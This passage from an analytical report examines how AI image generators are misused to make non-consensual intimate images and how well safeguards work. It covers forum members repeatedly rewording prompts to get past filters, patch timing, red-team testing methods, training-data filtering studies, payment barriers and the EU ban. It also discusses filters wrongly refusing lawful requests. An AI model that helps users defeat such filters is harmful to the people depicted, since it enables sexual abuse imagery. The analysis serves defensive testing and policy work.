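This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, which they rarely are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the filter has no gap of the kind forum members are looking for, and that otherwise each try succeeds with probability 0.002. The average chance per try is still 0.001, but 5,000 tries now give only about a 50% chance of at least one success, because every try fails if there is no gap. People who repeat each other's failed wordings also waste tries. But members who learn from near misses improve their chances as they go, which the calculation leaves out too.

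A patch can force the forum's members to search for a new working prompt. If they make 1,000 tries a day at the original odds, they need a day on average to find one. Suppose they post it at once and begin a new search whenever the provider blocks it. If each fix takes three weeks, about as long as Microsoft took after the first picture of Taylor Swift appeared on 4chan, a working prompt is available about 95% of the time. If each fix takes a day, this falls to 50%.

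A patch does more good if it also blocks similar wordings, because blocking one exact sentence may leave the next working prompt as easy to find as the last. If each new prompt is ten times harder to find, the forum needs ten days on average instead of one. If each fix takes one day, a working prompt is then available only about 9% of the time.

Evtimov and colleagues recommend that systems stop responding to someone who sends several bad inputs in a row. This would hinder a persistent individual, but a limit of ten tries per account would not affect the 100 people in the example. To notice them, a provider would have to look for similar refused requests across many accounts and read the forums where people post the results.

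### Six kinds of user

A single attacker can't represent every user in the field record, because a safeguard that stops one kind of user may be irrelevant to another. The table separates six kinds of user. Few of the measures in its last column have been properly tested, so the column lists what could plausibly help.

| User | Goal | Means | Substitutes | Safeguard that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
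| Casual requester | A picture of someone they know or follow | A photo and a plain request | Another service, or a request on a forum | Refusing revealing edits of real people by default |
| Hobbyist who enjoys beating filters | Success and praise | Time, many wordings and other people's results | Another filter | Output filters and fixes that cover similar wordings |
| Maker of adapters | Recognition, private use or income | A home computer and a set of photos | Other hubs, archives and private groups | Limits in the base model and checks when files are uploaded |
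| Paying customer | A picture without having to learn anything | A photo and a little money | Free tools or another seller | Action by payment companies and app stores |
| Commercial operator | Profit | Open-weight models, servers and advertising | A new name, host or payment method | Pressure on payments, hosting and promotion, and legal action |
| Determined offender | Harm to a particular person, or illegal material | Any of the above | Nearly all of the above | Layered safeguards, account records and investigation |

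Casual requesters are the easiest users to stop and, judging by X, may be the most numerous. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* points out that someone with no technical skill can upload a yearbook photo or social media picture to an "undressing" app and get a result within minutes. Because these users have put in so little effort, some will stop if the service refuses.

People who request pictures on forums usually don't get them. In the thread that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%) got a direct reply containa picture. Cui and colleagues found a much higher rate, 22.6%, but they counted any picture of the same person in the same thread. The stricter method misses pictures that makers posted without replying to anyone. By either count, most people who asked had a reason to try another way of getting the picture.

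Hobbyists react differently to a refusal because it is part of the appeal. An output filter discourages them more than a longer word list does, because it checks the picture rather than the wording. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies pay researchers who report weaknesses. These payments might also attract hobbyists who mainly want to win, but they would do little to attract those who want the picture itself.

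Prompt filters don't affect someone who trains adapters at home, and limits in the base model may not last. Cui and colleagues attribute two thirds of the videos they found to one open-weight model whose developers said they had filtered inappropriate material out of its training data. Makers also affect how many people request images. The five busiest request threads in the study all belonged to active makers, and requests surged when the most prolific one opened a new thread. This person posted 780 pictures and videos in 41 days, so banning them could have had a noticeable effect, at least for a while.

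Paying customers don't need technical skill. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents per picture, so a higher price would deter few people, but card payments leave a record. Customers also recruit new customers. Of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned a commercial "undressing" app in the study by Medeiros and colleagues, two thirds posted a referral link, which typically earned them credit for more pictures.

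Referral schemes give the operators of these apps cheap advertising. Medeiros and colleagues identified 54 apps, and 27% of the users who promoted them linked to more than one. Posts about the most popular app fell sharply in October 2025, after its operator changed the terms to allow it to cancel rewards and remove credits. One case is slim evidence, but it suggests that the referral schemes are a weak point that testing image filters would not reveal.

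The determined offender comes closest to the persistence of the attacker in academic papers, but may not have the same skill. No single filter will stop someone who can switch from a hosted service to an app, then download a model or pay someone else to make the picture. The most realistic approach to this person is to follow Evtimov and colleagues' general advice and put up as many barriers as possible, so that each attempt takes more effort. A hosted service's records of failed attempts can also help investigators, even when the offender eventually gets the picture somewhere else.

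People move between these groups. Medeiros and colleagues followed 172 named 4chan users who posted generated pictures, and found that 71 had first appeared in another role, usually just chatting. Of those 71, 40 had previously interacted with someone who taught others. This suggests that a threat model shouldn't treat a beginner's lack of skill as permanent. It doesn't prove that teaching made the difference, because the study gives no comparable figure for people who never began making pictures, and named users wrote less than 5% of the comments.

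### What this adds to testing

Tests of image safeguards should include photos of private people. A prompt that names an actress tests whether a filter recognises her name, not whether the service protects an unnamed woman in an uploaded picture. Testers could use photos of adult volunteers who have agreed to the exact test, and record whether the service refuses before it makes a picture. They should also test video, since about a third of the material Cui and colleagues found was video and someone can animate a single photo.

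Testers should also send the same request through every access point: the website, the app, the programming interface and any public account, on both free and paid plans. In mid-January 2026, a test of only Grok's account on X would have missed what its website still produced. Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from the way ordinary software combined the results of several AI models, which testing each model separately would miss.

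Repeated tries matter because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 tries, a test with 150 tries has only a 14% chance of detecting a failure. As a rule of thumb, after no failures in *n* independent tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. If 400 tries produce no failures, the rate could still be 0.75%, and a forum making 1,000 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tries without a failure.

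Tests of image safeguards should imitate what people do after a refusal, including repeating the request, rewording it and trying from a new account. Reporting the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts would show how often casual and persistent users succeed, whereas a single percentage combines them. Testers should also report how many harmless requests the same settings blocked.

Finally, providers should measure how long a posted bypass keeps working. They could record when a prompt first appeared in public, when they noticed it, when the fix reached every access point, and how many accounts had successfully copied it by then. Testers could then try close variants to see whether the fix covers more than the original wording. These records would miss private bypasses, but they would add to what a success rate shows. Two services with the same rate can allow very different amounts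 of abuse if one fixes a public bypass in an hour and the other takes three weeks.

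## Whether barriers reduce abuse or move it elsewhere

A provider that fixes a bypass within an hour protects its own service, but the people it turns away may go to another one. The dispute over whether safeguards are worthwhile is mainly about how many of them do.

Sceptics point out that people already have capable open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can add a filter. If a hosted service refuses a request, the user can download a model, ask a forum or pay an "undressing" site, so strict limits on hosted services may mostly inconvenience people with lawful requests. Some evidence supports this. 4chan users turned to adapters as mainstream services tightened moderation, and volunteers saved thousands of models that Civitai was about to delete.

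The opposing view is that most misuse is opportunistic. A teenager with a classmate's photo may use a tool that is one click away but be unwilling to spend a weekend learning to run a model at home. Revealing pictures fell from about half of Grok's posts on X to under a tenth within two weeks, which suggests that many requests depended on how easy they were to make.

Both views can be right about different users, so a filter's overall effect depends on how much of the blocked activity reappears elsewhere. Suppose a new filter cuts a service's abusive pictures from 1,000 a day to 200. If a quarter of the missing 800 turn up on other services, the total still falls by 600. The total would stay the same if all 800 reappeared, and it could rise if a few of the blocked users learned to run a model at home and then made far more pictures than before. To find out, researchers would need counts from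 other services for the same weeks, but the January counts of Grok's pictures covered only X.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, argues that companies' choices strongly affect how much abuse occurs. It begins with two image generators from 2022. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 that April as a hosted service. The company reported removing explicit images from the training data, filtering both prompts and pictures, blocking celebrities' names and suspending suspicious accounts. Researchers later got it to produce some explicit pictures, but according to the paper there is no known evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

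Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with open weights, a licence it could not enforce and a filter users could switch off. The model's training data included explicit images. In September, researchers published a technique for training such models to reproduce a person's face from three to five photos. Within months, communities had formed to make non-consensual images.

This sequence fits the argument, but the two generators differed in too many ways for a clean test. Stable Diffusion was open, was trained on explicit material and had new tools built by outsiders, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered most. Outsiders could also see what people shared about Stable Diffusion much more easily than what customers made privately with DALL·E 2, so the lack of evidence of abuse with DALL·E 2 doesn't show that there was little abuse.

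Later events suggest that openness was not the deciding factor. Nobody outside xAI could download the model behind Grok, yet it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour, according to the revised paper.

### Which video models people use for adult content

For the paper's main count, the team listed in October 2025 the general-purpose open-weight video models on Hugging Face that dated from 2024 or later and had over 10,000 downloads in the previous month. These models fell into ten families, each made up of one developer's related models.

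The researchers searched for each family's name on three general Reddit forums and three adult ones. They counted models on Civitai and in an archive of its content by searching with the adult filter on and off and subtracting one result from the other. They also counted videos on Civitai. They then divided each family's share of the adult results by its share of the ordinary results, so a ratio above 1 means people used that family disproportionately for adult content.

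Two model families accounted for 86% of the adult results on Reddit, compared with 40% of the ordinary ones. The leading family also made up 62% of the adult models and 94% of the adult videos on the hubs. Adult video-making therefore depends on very few base models, which gives their developers unusual influence.

It is less clear that those models are especially suited to adult content. The leading family also accounted for 91% of Civitai's ordinary videos, so its popularity there was not limited to adult content. The paper describes four families as disproportionately adult, but only the leading one has a ratio above 1 in all three counts. Another has a ratio of 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 among the models on the hubs. The leading family's Reddit ratio is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 2.54 in the main results and 1.39 in a comparison with xAI's generator. Including xAI's generator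 in the count doesn't explain the lower figure, because it should have raised the ratio slightly.

These counts use adult content as a proxy for non-consensual images, because searching for abusive images directly would have raised legal and ethical problems. The team acknowledges that the proxy works badly for cartoon pornography, but none of the ten families seemed to specialise in it.

Adult use is a less reliable proxy for abuse when measuring what a barrier achieves, because the two groups of users may react differently. Someone making lawful pornography with invented characters can switch to whichever model gives the best results, while someone who wants one humiliating picture of a former partner may accept a much worse result. A fall in adult use could therefore be larger or smaller than the fall in abuse.

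### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

*Video Deepfake Abuse* comes closest to an experiment when it compares successive versions of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first version on lightly filtered web images. For version 2, released in November 2022, it used software to remove adult images from the training data. It seems to have stopped doing so for Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023, although the company's report gives no details.

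| Version | Results on Civitai for three explicit search terms | Models tagged as adult | Adult models per ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Version 2 had 99.5% fewer adult models than version 1, but filtering can't explain the whole drop, because few people built anything with version 2. The ratios of adult to ordinary models imply that it had only about 930 ordinary models, compared with roughly 76,000 for version 1. At version 1's ratio, version 2 would have had about 460 adult models. It had 186, about 60% fewer.

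That percentage may be too low, because the filtering probably drove people away. Reddit users complained that version 2 was useless for generating nudity, but also that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The paper describes the link as an association and notes that changes in the model's design or users' preferences may also have contributed.

The comparison also includes an example of displacement. People who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1, and explicit images on Civitai kept increasing. Filtering evidently made one model unattractive for adult content but did not lower the total. Filtering could lower the total if most developers did it, or if new models became so much better that people stopped wanting the old ones.

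### The argument for friction

*Video Deepfake Abuse* calls the sceptics' position the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answers it with research on online piracy. According to one review, removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though the films could still be found. The paper predicts that small obstacles will matter at least as much here, because many of the people who make these images are minors with little technical skill. It adds that barriers keep abusive tools out of the mainstream and make it easier for the law to punish people who deliberately get around them.

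The piracy research is good evidence that modest inconvenience changes what people do, but weak evidence of how large the effect would be for intimate images. A film fan who can't find a pirated copy can rent the film, but someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no lawful substitute, so they may give up or search harder. The studies also measured legal sales, and abuse has no countable equivalent.

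The argument about timing is stronger, because a developer can fix a hosted service later but has only one chance to choose what goes into the first release of an open-weight model. A version of the LAION-5B image collection cleaned of child abuse images came out only in August 2024. By then developers had already trained widely used models on the original, and people still use those models.

### Filtering the training data

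*No Safe Dose* (May 2026) tests this choice by training the same image model seven times, changing only the size of the training collection and the share of unsafe images in it. A classifier labeled images as unsafe if they fell into any of nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. Each model then made one picture for each of 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were designed to draw out unsafe content. The last column of the table gives the results after each model had further training on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all safe.

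| Training images | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe pictures after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 30.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% |

The team controlled everything else, so this is evidence of causation, which the Stable Diffusion comparison could not provide. More unsafe training images led to more unsafe pictures, although the effect levelled off above 5%. The proportion of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to an unsafe picture rate of 20.6% in the collection of 7.9 million and 26.2% in the collection of one million.

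Filtering the training data helped only when prompts sought unsafe content. Harmless prompts produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time whatever the training data contained. Removing the unsafe images, which originally made up 1.2% of the data, cut pictures classified as nudity by about 40%, from 4.54% to 2.71% of the total, but cut those classified as sexual content by only about a quarter.

Even the fully filtered model produced an unsafe picture 16.6% of the time. To check whether its classifier had missed some unsafe training images, the team kept only images that four classifiers all labeled safe. The rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs instead of synthetic pictures raised it to 23.1%. The likely explanation is that a model can combine things it learned from harmless images into a harmful one. The text encoder converts a prompt into numbers for the image model. Replacing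 it with a version trained to ignore unsafe concepts lowered the rate to 9.6%.

The study's most discouraging result is that every model became less safe after further training on pictures that contained nothing unsafe, perhaps because the models learned to make more realistic images. Before this training, the filtered model was four percentage points better than the model trained on the original collection. Afterwards the gap was 1.3 points, close to the smallest difference that can be detected with 10,000 pictures.

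The study did not test adapters trained on explicit pictures, which are an attempt to undo the filtering, or likenesses of real people. Filtering would therefore mainly slow people who use a model unmodified and operators of "undressing" sites who want one that works without extra training, and would be a smaller obstacle to people who make adapters.

Developers can also train a finished model to lose an unwanted ability, a process called unlearning. Most such methods are fragile, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit images while leaving the model able to learn from harmless ones. Few developers seem to use filtering or unlearning. For the ten video model families, *Video Deepfake Abuse* found one sentence about filtering in one technical report, and another developer mentioned filtering by email. No developer reported using unlearning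 or testing what happens after someone retrains the model on explicit material.

### Checks by hosts and shared removals

A filter run by the company that hosts a model, like OctoML's on Civitai, would mostly stop casual users, who are the least likely to be able to run the model at home. But AI Forensics found that only 3% of the tools it examined had any moderation. It also tested nine leading image tools on a large model hub, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request, as Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web.

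Hubs could also share a list of the digital fingerprints of files they remove, as Wang and colleagues recommend. This would mostly slow people who copy models unchanged, because altering a single number in a file gives it a new fingerprint. The hubs would also have to record why each file was removed, since a model that breaks one hub's rules may be allowed on another. Otherwise, one moderator's mistake or one hub's stricter rules would spread to all of them. Wang and colleagues did not test how much copying a shared list would prevent.

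Search engines have a similar problem. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of only eight members were still online, but search results for 26 still listed pages from sites that had gone offline, for example because authorities had seized them. The team wants search engines to automatically remove every result for a seized site. That would spare these members a lasting association with the images, but would do little to stop people making new ones.

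### Payments and accounts

Payment companies have forced model hubs to change their rules, but a payment barrier does not necessarily stop someone from making a first picture. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), many "undressing" sites offer the first few pictures for free and require only an email address to register. Casual users may never have to pay. Cutting off payments would instead hurt the operator, who needs paying customers to cover the cost of the free pictures.

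Requiring an account works best as a barrier when accounts are hard to replace, for example because they require a bank card. Nobody can tell how much this mattered when X restricted access to paying subscribers, because X also changed its filters within days. Sites that lose their card payments may switch to another payment method or reopen under another name, so a study would have to follow both the operators and their customers to see how much business survived.

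### The EU ban

On December 2, 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers providers of systems intended to make such material, and providers of general systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must take into account bypasses that need no significant technical changes, which include most of the wordings people share on forums. The regulation also prohibits using any AI system to make such material, including by getting around its safeguards.

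According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines matter a great deal to a large provider, but less to an anonymous operator abroad whom regulators cannot find.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited "undressing" sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

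One day is far too soon to judge the law, but these figures provide a baseline. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. If EU visits fall in 2027 while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban would be a likely reason. Researchers would also have to check smaller sites and new names, and allow for people who use software to appear to be in another country.

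Most of the sites rely on users to tick a box confirming consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman who doesn't exist. None rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude version for free. Using a fictional woman kept the test ethical, but the results can't prove a violation because the ban protects only identifiable people. The article therefore suggests that regulators let testers use real photos donated for the purpose.

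Regulators can put pressure on the companies these sites rely on, even when they can't reach the operators. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta. Shultz and colleagues propose going further by requiring payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Such measures would mostly affect casual users, who find these services through searches, advertisements and app stores, since anyone who already has a model on their own computer doesn't need those companies.

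The ban also leaves out much of the abuse on X. It applies only to realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it usually doesn't cover an edit that puts a colleague in an ordinary bikini.

### What barriers cost other people

Legislators drew the ban narrowly to protect lawful images. The European Union's text allows medical simulations, virtual clothes fitting, art that doesn't realistically depict an identifiable person, and nudity that the person depicted has explicitly consented to. Filters seldom have the information needed to apply these exceptions, so a provider facing a large fine may find it safer to refuse all such images.

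Before the EU adopted the final text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decisions, warned that a ban could punish open-source developers for other people's misuse of their models, even if the developers had taken proper precautions. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the system and the way its developer released it. Courts and regulators still have to decide what is reasonable for a model that nobody can withdraw after its release.

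Even an accurate filter can refuse more lawful requests than abusive ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1% are abusive, and its filter catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It stops 9,000 abusive requests and 19,800 lawful ones. The wrongful refusals will mostly affect people whose work resembles the prohibited material, such as painters of nudes, clinics explaining breast surgery and journalists illustrating reports on sexual violence.

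Filtering training data has a similar drawback that is harder to see. The strictest filter in *No Safe Dose* discarded an extra 14.7% of the images, over a million, and lowered the unsafe rate by three points. Most of those images were flagged by only one of the three additional classifiers, so many were probably harmless. Images of weapons made up more than a third of those the original filter removed, but removing them made little difference to the results. Developers could therefore filter nudity strictly and keep more images of weapons, which a news illustrator might need. *No Safe Dose* found no loss of quality, but it tested the models with everyday captions, which would not show whether they had become worse at anatomy or life drawing.

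Strict filters can also displace lawful users. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues suggested that the rules of mainstream services had pushed people who wanted explicit pictures towards open-weight models. An artist who moves to a model hub for that reason does nothing wrong, but adds to the audience and income of a site where others may be looking for a model that reproduces a real person's face.
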